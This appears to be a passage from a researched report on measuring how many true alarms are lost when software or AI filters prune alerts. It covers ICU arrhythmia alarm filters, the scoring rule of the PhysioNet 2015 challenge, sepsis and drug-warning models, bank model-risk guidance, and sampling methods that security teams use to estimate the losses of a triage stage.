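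On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced general guidance from 2011 on checking models. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describes it as more flexible and notes that it also replaced a 2021 statement written specifically for anti-money-laundering systems.

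The new guidance is not binding. KPMG notes that a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for departing from it, although regulators may still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. Banks therefore have more freedom to decide how often to test below their thresholds, and examiners have fewer fixed requirements to cite if a bank doesn't test.

Orman, writing for Bank Director, expects the guidance to have a limited practical effect on money-laundering systems. It narrows the definition of a model, but he argues that most transaction monitoring and alert scoring would still count as models, and that banks remain responsible for validating models they buy from suppliers. He also expects banks to keep analysing outcomes, which for alert triage has to include some of the closed alerts.

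The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the law firm Davis Polk. The agencies have promised a request for information on how banks use AI. Until they issue more specific guidance, a bank that lets a language-model agent close alerts has no model-risk guidance written for that agent. The bank is still legally required to report suspicious activity, and the OCC enforced that requirement against Community Federal without needing to establish what kind of software had closed the alerts.

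## True alarms lost in clinical monitoring

Bedside alarms are easier to check than alerts a bank has closed unread, which the bank has to pay an investigator to look into. A bedside monitor can store the heart trace from the minutes around each alarm, whether or not anyone came to the bed. Experts can read the traces years later and judge the alarms a filter would have silenced in the same way as those it would have let through. This is probably why medical researchers have long published both the share of false alarms their software removes and the share of true alarms it loses, which security companies seldom do.

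Most reported losses of true alarms fall between 1% and 15%, though some papers describe them in ways that make them look smaller. Nearly all of the figures come from stored recordings rather than from wards where software silenced alarms during patient care.

### Checking the heart trace against the pulse

A bedside monitor measures the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest. Its software detects the spike from each heartbeat and sounds an alarm when the pattern of spikes matches a rule, such as no spike for four seconds. If an electrode comes loose or the signal is weak, the software may find no spikes even though the heart is beating normally.

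The blood-pressure check described in the first section guards against this mistake. In *Reducing False Alarm Rates for Critical Arrhythmias*, Aboukhalil, Nielsen and colleagues (2008) tested it on 5,386 alarms for life-threatening rhythms from 447 intensive care patients. For each alarm, the software uses the pressure signal from 13 seconds before the alarm to four seconds after it. For most types of alarm, it first checks that the pressure wave is clean enough to use, and lets the alarm sound if it isn't.

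The software then looks for the same event in the pulse. For asystole, it silences the alarm if the longest gap between pulses is three seconds or less. For a racing heart, it silences the alarm if the rate calculated from the pulse is more than 20 beats a minute below the monitor's limit.

| Alarm | What sets it off | False alarms removed | True alarms lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No beat for 4 seconds | 93.5% of 525 | 0 of 54 |
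| Extreme bradycardia | Heart rate below 40 | 81.0% of 210 | 0 of 507 |
| Extreme tachycardia | Heart rate above 140 | 63.7% of 433 | 0 of 1,444 |
| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic quivering for 4 seconds | 58.2% of 249 | 0 of 64 |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Five or more fast beats in a row from the lower chambers | 33.0% of 885 | 9.4% of 1,015 |

The check silenced 9.4% of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms, about 95, along with about 290 false ones. Aboukhalil and colleagues suggested leaving ventricular tachycardia alarms out of the check until the method improved. The check would then have removed 47% of all false alarms instead of 59.7%, and it would have lost no true ones in these recordings. The loss of true alarms across all five types is listed as 2.4% in their results table, but it is 3.1% when calculated from their counts.

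The zeros in the last column aren't equally convincing. Those for slow and fast heart rates are based on almost 2,000 true alarms, but the zero for asystole is based on 54, and the researchers had used 35 of those to choose the settings. Even if the check lost one true asystole alarm in ten, it would have about a 14% chance of losing none of the other 19.

The researchers first found the settings that lost the fewest true alarms, then chose from these the ones that removed the most false alarms. For bradycardia, the chosen settings removed about 80% of the false alarms in the training data and lost no true ones. Other settings could have removed 82% of the false alarms, but would have lost as many as 80% of the true ones. Someone tuning the software only to reduce false alarms might have chosen those settings.

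Even with stored traces, reviewers can't always tell which alarms are true. Two reviewers separately judged each of an initial 8,636 alarms, and for 26% of them, they disagreed or at least one was unsure. An experienced physician or engineer then settled those cases. This method is still much better than judging alarms by how a busy nurse responded at the time, but a few wrong labels could noticeably change a loss rate of 3%.

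The monitors probably missed more events than the check silenced. Aboukhalil and colleagues estimated from earlier research that the recordings contained 200 to 300 dangerous episodes that never set off an alarm. Philips, which made the monitors, helped fund the study and employed two of its authors.

### What the 2015 challenge rewarded

In 2015 the research website PhysioNet ran a public contest to suppress false heart alarms. *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes a set of 1,250 alarms from three manufacturers' monitors at four hospitals in the US and Europe. Contestants could train their programs on 750 of them. The organisers kept the other 500 hidden and tested each team's program on them. Of those 500, 157 were true.

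In the real-time event, programs could use only data from before the alarm. The best team removed 88% of the false alarms and lost 8% of the true ones. In a second event, programs could also use data from the 30 seconds after the alarm, and the winning team removed 80% of the false alarms and lost 1% of the true ones. The second event used 250 of the test alarms, so the 1% was probably a single alarm.

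The American standard that Aboukhalil and colleagues worked to requires monitors to signal asystole (a stopped heart) and dangerous heart rates within ten seconds of onset. The monitors took five or six seconds to raise an alarm, which left about four to check it. Clifford and colleagues thought the better results with more time might justify reconsidering the limit. A thirty-second delay could be acceptable for a rhythm that the patient can tolerate for that long, but it would be hard to defend for asystole.

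The organisers scored each program with this formula:

$\text{score} = \dfrac{100 \cdot (TP + TN)}{TP + TN + FP + 5 \cdot FN}$

TP is the number of true alarms the program let through, TN the false alarms it silenced, FP the false alarms it let through, and FN the true alarms it lost. Despite the 5, losing a true alarm is less than five times as bad as letting a false one through, and the exact ratio depends on how well the program is already doing.

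If a program lets through one more false alarm, the top of the fraction falls by 1 and the bottom stays the same. If it loses one more true alarm, the top falls by 1 and the bottom rises by 4. Write s for the score divided by 100. For small changes, the lost true alarm then costs 1 + 4s times as much as the extra false one. At the winning real-time score of 81.39, that is about 4.3 times. For a program that scores 40, it is only 2.6 times, so weaker programs had less reason to protect true alarms. (A program that let every alarm through would score 31.4, and one that silenced everything would score 30.4.)

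In the 30-second event, one team removed 88% of the false alarms and lost 5% of the true ones, while another removed 80% and lost 1%. Their scores were almost the same, at 84.96 and 85.04. Many intensive care doctors would surely prefer the second program, at least for asystole, but the formula gives every type of alarm the same weight. The formula was at least public and penalised lost alarms, but a high score doesn't mean that a program is safe.

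### Later models on the same alarms

Several later papers claim better results than the 2015 entries. In *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* (Au-Yeung, Sahani and colleagues, 2019), a random-forest model (a vote among many decision trees) scored 83.08 in real time. It removed 85% of the false alarms and lost 5% of the true ones.

However, the model scored only 79.89 at first, below the 2015 winner. After seeing that it had done badly on bradycardia, the researchers replaced that part of the method and ran the hidden test again. The new rule lost 3% of the true bradycardia alarms instead of 26%, though it let more false ones through. The change was reasonable, but the second score no longer measures performance on unseen data.

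Au-Yeung and colleagues also had to decide how heavily to penalise lost true alarms during training. Their best scores came from weighting a lost true alarm only 1 to 1.4 times as heavily as a false one. They acknowledge that they chose these values to maximise the score and did not analyse what the ratio should be for patients.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2022) report in *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction* that their neural network beat all the real-time entries on the hidden alarms. The network compares the ten seconds before the alarm with an earlier stretch of the same patient's trace, much as a cardiologist might check whether an odd-looking heartbeat is normal for that person. It also uses the output of the rules that won in 2015.

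Other papers make it hard to see how many true alarms were lost. The model in Mousavi, Fotoohinasab and Afghah's *Single-modal and multi-modal false arrhythmia alarm reduction* (2020) had a sensitivity of 93.88%, so it lost about 6% of true alarms, although the paper says that it suppresses false alarms "without ignoring the true alarms". The result with all three signals comes from only 220 recordings, all from the contest's public training set, because the hidden alarms weren't available.

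*False arrhythmia alarm reduction in the intensive care unit* reports its losses more clearly but makes them look small. The 2017 paper says that its improved version of an earlier algorithm introduced "3.6% false negatives". The improved version's sensitivity was 0.908, so it lost 9.2% of true alarms. The two figures agree if the 3.6% is a share of all alarms, since about 39% of the alarms in the public contest data were true. A hospital that took 3.6% as the share of true alarms lost would expect fewer than half of the actual losses.

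### Ventricular tachycardia since 2023

Ventricular tachycardia alarms, which gave Aboukhalil and colleagues the most trouble, now have their own public dataset, VTaC. It contains 5,037 of these alarms from three US hospitals. At least two experts judged each alarm, and 1,441 (29%) were true.

*Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings* (Farayola, Michael and colleagues, 2025) trained neural networks on VTaC. It reports that one network correctly identified 93% of true alarms and 85% of false ones, with a precision of 94% for true alarms and 83% for false. These four figures can't all be right, because they imply that about 72% of the test alarms were true, which doesn't match VTaC. They fit the dataset almost perfectly if the labels "true" and "false" were swapped. In that case the network removed 93% of the false alarms and lost 15% of the true ones, about twice the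 7% loss that the reported figures imply.

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) is the most careful recent work. Its software can keep an alarm, silence it, or defer it to a person when the evidence is poor. The user sets a limit on the share of silenced alarms that are true. The software tries up to 885 combinations of settings on a sample of labelled alarms. It uses one only if it can show, with 95% confidence after allowing for the number of combinations tried, that this share will stay within the limit.

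On VTaC's standard test of 482 alarms, with a budget of 5%, the software silenced 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the true ones. That 1.5% is only about two of 137 true alarms, so the real loss rate could easily be 4% or 5%. With a budget of 10%, the software silenced 87.4% of the false alarms and about 9% of the true ones, or 12 of the 137. If deferred alarms count as let through, the 5% setting scores 80.2 on the 2015 contest formula and the 10% setting scores 80.4, even though the 10% setting loses six times as many true alarms.

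The budget isn't a limit on the loss rate, as Syed and Yasaei take care to explain. It limits the share of silenced alarms that are true, which is the complement of the negative predictive value from the first section. In a larger experiment with the 10% budget, 6.8% of the silenced alarms were true, comfortably inside the limit. But they made up 690 of 4,323 true alarms, a loss rate of 16%. (The researchers trained the model three times, so these totals count each alarm three times.)

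The guarantee also needs a lot of labelled data. When the researchers chose the settings on one set of alarms and checked them on another, only one of 15 runs could meet the 5% budget using all 885 combinations, and six could using a simpler set of 59. A 2% budget could almost never be met. The calculation also treats alarms as independent, although several often come from the same patient.

| Source | Alarms tested | False alarms removed | True alarms lost |
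|---|---|---|---|
| Aboukhalil and colleagues | Five types | 59.7% | 3.1% |
| Clifford and colleagues, best real-time entry | Five types | 88% | 8% |
| Clifford and colleagues, best entry with 30 more seconds | Five types | 80% | 1% |
| Au-Yeung and colleagues | Five types | 85% | 5% |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Five types | 92% | 6% |
| Aboukhalil and colleagues | Ventricular tachycardia | 33% | 9.4% |
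| Farayola and colleagues, labels corrected | Ventricular tachycardia | 93% | 15% |
| Syed and Yasaei, 5% budget | Ventricular tachycardia | 74.8% | 1.5% |
| Syed and Yasaei, 10% budget | Ventricular tachycardia | 87.4% | 9% |

In 2008, a filter for ventricular tachycardia alarms removed a third of the false alarms and lost about 9% of the true ones. By 2026, a filter with nearly the same loss removed 87% of the false alarms. The alarms came from different hospitals and monitors, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is so wide that the later filter is probably better at telling true alarms from false ones, and didn't just have an easier test. This supports the argument that a good filter can make a ward much quieter without losing many true alarms.

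Whether patients would benefit depends on the break-even condition from the second section. Suppose a unit responds in time to 90% of its true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. With the stricter setting, which loses 1.5% of true alarms, the unit would respond in time to more of them overall if the quieter ward raised its rate to 91.4% of the alarms that still sound. With the looser setting, the rate would need to reach almost 99%. Reaching 91.4% seems achievable, especially since nurses in the video study were much slower to reach the patients with the most alarms, but almost 99% would leave very little room for ordinary delays.

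### From recordings to patients

Few of these filters seem to be in clinical use. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* (Johnson, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2016) cites a review of software that detects faulty signals in intensive care. The review found that most of these algorithms lacked proper validation, that researchers rarely tested them in real time, and that hospitals usually didn't use them. Manufacturers also process the signals inside their monitors in ways they don't disclose, so a filter built for one company's monitor may not work on another's.

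Manufacturers have also developed filters. When Aboukhalil and colleagues wrote, GE was waiting for US approval of an algorithm called Intellirate, which checks heart alarms against other pulse signals. In a test of GE's approach, the share of alarms that were true rose from 74% to 86%, while the system caught 94% of real events both before and after. The filter apparently lost no true alarms, but the test included only 151 alarms, with no breakdown by type.

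The 69 papers reviewed in *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (Chromik, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2022) mostly support the conclusion that software can tell many false alarms from true ones in recordings. The reviewers went further, concluding that there was "strong evidence" that such systems can reduce alarm fatigue. However, they found no standard measure of alarm fatigue, expected many of the papers to be feasibility studies by the systems' inventors, and assumed that failed attempts were less likely to be published.

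Chromik and colleagues also found that most papers on reducing alarms dealt only with technically false ones. These filters can use blood pressure to confirm that a heart hasn't stopped, but not to tell whether a real dip in oxygen will correct itself. So even a perfect version of them would leave the non-actionable alarms, which on some wards make up most of the unnecessary ones.

AI also screens alerts from heart monitors implanted under the skin, which send a clinic a short heart trace when they detect a possible rhythm problem. Medtronic's AccuRhythm, for example, filters false alerts from the company's own devices. Cardiologists can later judge whether the removed alerts were false if the company keeps the traces. They would need to count patients as well as alerts, because someone with frequent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, may send dozens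 of alerts, while someone whose heart pauses once may send only one.

### Hospital projects that reported no harm

Most hospitals that want fewer alarms change the limits at which the monitors sound, or add a short delay so that brief dips don't set them off, rather than buy an AI filter. These projects often report far fewer alarms and no harm to patients, but they are rarely big enough to detect harm.

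In *Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates*, Mammone (2014) compared two neuroscience intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. In one unit, she lowered the blood oxygen level that triggered an alarm from 90% to 88% and lengthened the delay before the alarm sounded from 5 to 15 seconds. Nurses in that unit also began to prepare patients' skin more carefully and replace the electrodes every day. The other unit made no changes.

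Low-oxygen alarms in the first unit fell from 0.85 to 0.30 an hour per patient, while those in the other unit rose slightly. But the total number of audible alarms fell only from 6.73 to 6.25 an hour, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Low-oxygen alarms had been only a small share of the total, so removing most of them probably did little to reduce alarm fatigue. The new electrode routine didn't reduce the share of critical heart alarms that were false.

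Mammone concluded that the new oxygen settings were safe. In the six months before the change, the unit had four cardiac arrests and two cases of acute breathing trouble. In the six months after, it had two arrests and one case of acute breathing trouble. She calls this a considerable reduction, but arrests also fell from three to one in the unit whose settings did not change. Numbers this small vary a great deal by chance.

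She also calculated the rates per 1,000 patients discharged from the whole hospital, which had about 15,000 discharges in each six-month period. The unit had about 120 patients a month, or just over 700 in six months. The first six emergencies therefore affected about 0.8% of the unit's patients, which is about 20 times the published rate.

If the new settings had doubled that risk, from 0.8% to 1.6%, Mammone would have needed about 2,900 patients before the change and 2,900 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of significance. At 120 patients a month, each period would have taken two years. Detecting a rise from 0.8% to 1.2% would have required about 9,700 patients in each period, or between six and seven years each. Her power calculation covered the number of alarms, not emergencies, and the trial was large enough to detect a change in alarms.

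None of this means the change was dangerous. The longer delay only cancels alarms for dips that end within 15 seconds, so a patient whose oxygen stays low still sets one off. The hospital already used the same settings outside intensive care without any reported harm, and a safety board could have stopped the trial. Lowering the limit is a little riskier, because a patient who stays at 89% no longer sets off an alarm. In the recovery-unit trial from the second section, lowering the limit further, to 85%, led to more episodes of low oxygen.

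Other hospitals have changed the heart rate limits that trigger alarms. Mammone mentions that Whalen and colleagues widened these limits in a project at Boston Medical Center to reduce nuisance alarms. Emergencies are usually less common on general wards than in intensive care, so a project on a general ward would need even more patients to show that it had done no harm. It would be faster to have clinicians review the stored readings for alarms that the new settings had silenced and judge which alarms needed a response.

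The expected benefits can also be doubtful. Jacques and Williams (2016), in *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue*, cite a study in which an 88% limit with a 15-second delay cut alarms by more than 80%. Mammone traces an 85% figure claimed by Masimo, an oxygen monitor maker, to the same study, and notes that the study's data came mostly from a Masimo system that intensive care units don't typically use. In intensive care, the same settings cut low-oxygen alarms by about 60%.

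### What hospitals have to do about alarms

The Joint Commission's safety goal on alarms, announced for 2014, required hospitals to have policies on who may change or switch off an alarm. It set no limit on the share of true alarms a hospital could lose, so a hospital could comply without measuring that share.

Jacques and Williams recommend fitting alarm limits to each patient. For example, someone with chronic lung disease may normally have a blood oxygen level of 88%, and a doctor might decide to act only when it falls to 80%. An alarm set at 88% would go off constantly for that patient, but leaving it at 80% could make it dangerously late for the next person in the bed. Many hospitals require a doctor's order or the agreement of two nurses to change the limits. This makes staff less likely to silence an alarm carelessly, but it also helps explain why so many monitors stay on their factory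 settings.

Jacques and Williams also point out that patients and their relatives sometimes find ways to silence alarms themselves. A study that examines only the monitor's settings would miss true alarms lost this way.

### Sepsis models and patient risk scores

Hospitals also use software to predict which patients are about to get worse. Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some critics of AI triage cite cases where such a model never flags a patient who turns out to have sepsis. These misses are a real danger, but they are detection failures rather than pruning losses, because there was no alarm to remove.

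A final count of missed patients can obscure whether the model failed to flag them or a filter closed their warnings. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis, the model flags 60 of them, and a filter meant to spare the nurses closes six of those 60 warnings. The hospital has missed 46 patients, 40 of whom the model never flagged. The filter's loss rate is 10%, and replacing it would recover at most six patients. A hospital that knew only the total might spend its money on replacing the filter when it needed a better model.

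Chromik and colleagues describe research on predicting each patient's risk of dying and giving lower priority to alarms from low-risk patients. This makes sense when two alarms sound at once and only one nurse is free. Silencing alarms on this basis is riskier, because the score measures the patient's general risk, not what is happening when the alarm sounds. If a patient who seemed to be recovering well suddenly went into cardiac arrest, their score would be low and staff would be least likely to be watching them already.

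### Hiding drug warnings that doctors ignore

Doctors override most warnings about drug interactions, so an obvious use of AI is to predict which ones they will override and hide those. Every override is recorded, so there is plenty of training data, but an override doesn't prove that the warning was wrong.

Suppose doctors receive 1,000 alarms and override 900, 30 of them by mistake. A model that hides exactly those 900 has predicted the doctors' overrides perfectly, but it has also removed 30 true alarms. Its supplier could argue that this changes nothing because the doctors were already ignoring those 30.

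The argument holds only if the doctors ignored the 30 for reasons unrelated to the number of warnings. But the chart review cited by Ancker and colleagues linked inappropriate overrides to the number of non-critical alerts. If that link is causal, doctors would have heeded some of the 30 warnings once the other 870 were gone. The model hides them because it was trained on the decisions of overloaded doctors, so part of the benefit that a shorter list should bring is lost. To avoid this, a hospital could have pharmacists review a sample of the overridden warnings and train the model on their judgements instead.

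## Measuring how many true alarms the pruning stage loses

Pharmacists who re-read a sample of hidden drug warnings, or analysts who re-read a sample of closed security alerts, will soon notice the common kinds of mistake. Measuring how many true alarms the pruning stage loses takes far more work, because very few closed alerts are true alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts a day, reviewers would have to find three true alarms among 8,994 closed alerts.

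Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts gives the most trustworthy estimate of how many true alarms are lost, but few teams can review enough of them. Other methods take less work, but each fails to detect some kinds of loss.

### What to count

If L is the number of true alarms the stage closes in a given period and P the number it passes on, then

$\text{loss rate} = \dfrac{L}{L + P}$

In the example, L is 3 and P is 7. The team can usually take P from its reviewers' records, but it has to estimate L.

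Attacks that the detector never flagged belong in neither number. In Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, for example, 46 of the 73 planted attacks never reached an analyst when Gemini 4 did the triage, but the model lost only 12 of them. The other 34 had never raised an alert, so even a perfect model would have missed them. A true alarm that the stage passed on and a reviewer then dismissed still belongs in P, because the stage did not remove it.

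The loss rate also depends on where the pruning stage begins. Canale ran a complete pipeline on three newly generated simulations, in which the detectors found 128 attacks. Fixed rules ensured that 105 reached analysts and left the other 23 to Gemini 4, which lost four. Those four are 17% of the attacks the model decided on, but 3% of those that entered the stage. A buyer comparing models needs the first figure, and a SOC measuring its pipeline's losses needs the second.

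Security teams should calculate the loss rate per incident as well as per alert, because the per-alert rate alone can make a model look much worse than it is. In three earlier simulations of the same pipeline, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained signs of an attack, but it lost none of the 25 attacks it decided on, because each attack still had another alert open.

A loss rate can't be calculated from data with no true alarms. Bolzoni and Etalle had this problem when they tested their APHRODITE filter on a university web server, where Snort, one of their two detectors, raised only false alarms. They pointed out that they could easily have removed them all, but that this would not have shown how well the filter kept alarms about real attacks.

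### Random samples of closed alerts

If a team reviews a random 300 of the 8,994 closed alerts each day, it will find an average of 0.1 lost alarms a day, out of the three there are to find. On nine days out of ten it will find none, although the stage is losing 30% of true alarms.

The rule of three gives a quick way to interpret a clean sample. If the true share of lost alarms among closed alerts is p, the chance that n random reviews find none is about $e^{-np}$. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n clean reviews the team can be 95% confident that

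$p < \dfrac{3}{n}$

If 300 pruned alerts are reviewed and none is a true alarm, the share of true alarms among all pruned alerts could still be as high as 1%, or about 90 lost alarms a day. Only seven true alarms a day get through the pruning stage, so it could be losing anywhere from none to 93% of true alarms.

| What the team wants to show, with 95% confidence | Clean reviews needed | Time at 300 a day |
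|---|---|---|
| At most 90 true alarms lost a day | 300 | 1 day |
| At most 1 lost a day | About 27,000 | 90 days |
| Loss rate of at most 2% | About 189,000 | 21 months |

The 27,000 reviews equal three full days of closed alerts. The last row assumes that seven true alarms a day get through, so a loss rate of 2% means losing one every seven days. Few teams can go 21 months without a change in their filter or their attackers.

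Sampling works better when the loss is large. If the stage loses three true alarms a day, reviewing 300 alerts a day for a year should turn up about 36 of them. The team could then say the loss rate is probably between 23% and 37%, a range narrow enough to decide whether to change the threshold.

Lawyers use a similar check, called an elusion test, when software sorts documents before a trial. They draw a random sample of the documents the software discarded and count how many were relevant. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that were relevant, and it can be low even when the software has discarded many of the relevant documents. If the software discards a million documents and 0.5% of them are relevant, it has missed 5,000 relevant documents. If it kept only 5,000 relevant ones, its loss rate is 50%. In the alert example, elusion is 0.03% and the loss rate is 30%.

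Tevet (2025) reports in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* that Intezer's analysts evaluate a random 5% of the alerts its AI processes. With the example's figures, that sample would include about 450 closed alerts a day and find a lost true alarm roughly once a week. For a customer with a tenth of the alerts, it would find five or six a year. The precision of the estimate depends much more on the number of alerts reviewed than on the percentage, so a supplier can measure its average loss across many customers quite well and still know little about the loss for any one of them.

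Expel's *How to measure SOC quality* describes using ISO 2859-1, an industrial standard for deciding how many items to inspect from a batch. For a batch of 8,994, the standard's usual starting point is 200 items. That sample is large enough to detect a fault rate of one in 50, but too small to reliably detect the example's rate of one lost alarm in 3,000 closed alerts. The method suits Expel's broader aim of checking the quality of investigations and reports, where faults should be more common.

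InfoGuard's *AI Analyses in the SOC* describes checking more alerts when the measured quality of its AI's analyses falls and fewer when it stays high. This saves effort, but a run of batches with no missed true alarms is weak evidence about rare misses. At the example's 30% loss rate, a team reviewing 300 closed alerts a day would have more than a one in three chance of finding no misses for ten days in a row. If it then cut back its reviews, it would be even less likely to discover the problem.

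The team can also draw its sample from live alerts. Bolzoni and Etalle describe an earlier system, ALAC, that regularly sent an analyst a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have handled alone. ALAC's designer did this to keep the system stable as it learned from analysts' decisions, but a team can use the same alerts to estimate losses. To estimate the total, the team has to scale up the number of missed attacks found in the sample. In tests with smaller samples, ALAC appeared to miss fewer attacks because analysts found fewer of its mistakes, but it actually missed more.

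### Looking harder where misses are likelier

Most pruning stages score each alert and close those below a threshold. The true alarms they lose tend to score just below it, so a team can find more of them by reviewing a larger share of the high-scoring closed alerts than of the low-scoring ones. To keep its estimate of lost alarms unbiased, the team counts each true alarm it finds as 1 divided by that alert's chance of being selected for review. For example, if the team reviews one in six closed alerts in a score range, each true alarm it finds there counts as six.

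Suppose that over 30 days the stage closes about 270,000 alerts, 90 of them true, and passes on 210 true alarms, so the real loss rate is 30%. The team can do 9,000 reviews, which it divides between the two groups below.

| Closed alerts | Number | True alarms among them | Reviewed | Average number found | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 30,000 | 72 | 5,000 (1 in 6) | 12 | 6 |
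| Low-scoring | 240,000 | 18 | 4,000 (1 in 60) | 0.3 | 60 |

In about three months out of four, the team will find no true alarms among the low-scoring alerts. If it finds the usual 12 near the threshold in such a month, L is 12 × 6 = 72, and the estimated loss rate is 72/(72 + 210), or 26%. If it also finds one true alarm in the low-scoring group, that alarm counts as 60, so L rises to 132 and the estimate to 39%.

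Even if nothing else about the month looks different, it is better to keep that find than to ignore it as a fluke, and to pool several months and investigate how a true alarm got such a low score. Estimates from months with no such find are slightly too low, and the occasional high estimate makes the average correct. If the team always discarded these finds, it would keep reporting about 26% and never count the low-scoring losses.

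Even if reviewers find no true alarms among the low-scoring alerts in a month, many could still have been lost. By the rule of three, if 4,000 reviews find none, there could still be as many as 180 lost alarms among the 240,000, which would put the overall loss rate at about 55%.

If the team moved another 2,500 reviews to the group near the threshold, it would find 18 lost alarms on average instead of 12. But it would then review only one in 160 of the low-scoring alerts, and finding a single lost alarm there would push the estimate to 52%. So the sample that finds the most lost alarms doesn't give the best estimate of how many there are. Here the team would get the steadiest estimate by assigning slightly more than half of its reviews to the low-scoring group, even though most of those reviews would find no lost alarms.

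Every closed alert needs some chance of being sampled. U.S. Bank's tests covered only cases just below its limits, so nobody could use them to work out how many true alarms the bank had lost in total. A sample of closed alerts also can't include alerts that an exclusion stopped a rule from raising. To count those, the team would have to keep a silent copy of the original rule running and log the alerts it would have raised.

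To estimate how many incidents were lost, the team also has to allow for the number of alerts each one raised. If it reviews one closed alert in 30, it has a 3% chance of selecting the only alert from a small attack, but about a 97% chance of selecting at least one alert from an attack that raised 100. When the team finds a true alarm, it should look up every alert from the same attack and check whether any reached an analyst in time. If none did, the team counts the incident as 1 divided by the chance that the sample would include at least one of its alerts.

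### Planted events

Much of the work of measuring losses is finding true alarms, so it helps to create some. A team can stage attacks, or send test payments that imitate fraud, and check which of the resulting alerts the stage closes. Every planted event is a true alarm, so if the stage closes none of 150, that is enough to show that it loses less than 2% of such events. Supporting the same claim about real events would require randomly reviewing about 189,000 closed alerts.

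The measured loss rate depends on which attacks the tester plants and in what proportions. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from web scanning. A system could have closed the other five, including both alerts about an intruder gaining extra privileges, and still reported a loss rate of 2.2%. A team that plants events should report the loss for each type separately and then weight the types by how common or harmful they are.

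Planted events can also be too easy to recognise. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, examined a public collection of web attacks in which a test program had sent every attack in the same kind of request. A simple classifier could perfectly separate these attacks from normal traffic without reading the attack itself. When the researchers inserted each attack into a genuine request, the same classifier did no better than chance.

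The researchers also tested models on recent exploits taken from a vulnerability scanner. One model, trained partly on older exploits from the same scanner, flagged 99% of the new ones. But it also flagged 89% of their "benign twins", requests in which the researchers had replaced the attack with a harmless value. It had mostly learned to recognise the scanner's requests. A SOC should therefore plant harmless twins alongside its test attacks and check that the stage treats the two differently. Recognising a test can also have the opposite effect, since some triage products close alerts from penetration tests as expected activity.

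Canale proposes running synthetic attacks every night as a regression test, to check whether anything has become worse since the last change. Planted events work well for this because the team compares the system with itself on the same attacks. They are much less useful for measuring how the system handles attacks the team hasn't thought of. Canale's complete pipeline caught 113 of 128 attacks of the types its rules were tuned on, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types. The triage model lost none of these attacks, so the whole drop came from earlier steps. A nightly test limited to the familiar types would not have detected that drop.

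### Trial runs and look-backs

Before letting a filter close any alarms, a team can run it for a few weeks with its verdicts hidden from reviewers, who work as usual. The team then counts how many of the true alarms the reviewers found the filter would have closed. The test loses no alarms, and the hidden verdicts can't influence the reviewers.

A team that needs a filter rarely has time to read every alert. If it reads a random 1,000 of its 10,000 daily alerts, it should find about 30 true alarms in a month. If the filter would have closed nine of those, the estimated loss rate is 30%, with a plausible range of 15% to 49%. If reviewers instead choose the alerts that look most serious, they will mostly find true alarms that any filter would keep, and the estimate will be too low. A trial also doesn't show how attackers, customers or the filter itself will change afterwards.

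Once the filter is live, the team can check whether it closed alerts from each confirmed incident. This takes little effort and often shows why the filter went wrong, but it estimates the loss rate poorly, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

If the team includes every confirmed incident, it will have discovered most of them through alerts that survived pruning, so the loss rate will look too low. If it includes only incidents reported by outsiders, the rate will probably look too high, because outsiders disproportionately report attacks that the SOC missed. An attack that an analyst stops in the first hour, for example, never leads to a ransom demand. Look-backs are therefore less useful for estimating the loss rate than for choosing which types of alert to sample more heavily.

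### Two ways of finding the same attacks

A way of finding attacks that doesn't rely on the filter can help measure how many true alarms the filter loses. Some SOCs employ threat hunters, who search logs for intruders without waiting for an alert. Suppose the filter passes 70 true alarms in a year, each from a different attack. The hunters find 20 attacks that had raised an alert, and 12 of these are among the 70, so the filter removed the alerts for the other 8.

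The filter has passed 12 of the hunters' 20 attacks, or 60%. If those 20 are typical, the 70 it passed should also be 60% of the total, so the total is

$N = \dfrac{70 \times 20}{12} \approx 117$

The pruning stage lost about 47 true alarms, a loss rate of 40%. This estimate comes from capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. They mark one catch, release it and count the marked fish in the next. Because the hunters' sample has only 20 attacks, the loss rate could be anywhere from roughly 19% to 64% through chance alone.

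As before, the team must leave out attacks that the detector never flagged, even if the hunters found them.

The method also assumes that an attack the filter passes is no easier for the hunters to find than one it closes. In practice, noisy attacks are easier for both the filter and the hunters to catch. Suppose there were 140 true alarms, half from noisy attacks and half from quiet ones. The filter passes 90% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones, and the hunters find about 18% of the noisy ones and 11% of the quiet ones. This would produce the same counts (70 passed by the filter, 20 found by the hunters and 12 caught by both), but the true loss rate would be 50%.

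The bias is worse if hunters use open alerts as leads, because they will then mostly find attacks whose alerts the filter kept. If they search among closed alerts instead, the estimate of lost true alarms will be too high. For a bank, customers' fraud claims are a more independent second source, though they leave out fraudulent charges that nobody notices.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

The methods described so far measure the loss after someone has chosen a threshold. Statisticians have also developed ways to choose the threshold so that the loss rate should stay below a set limit.

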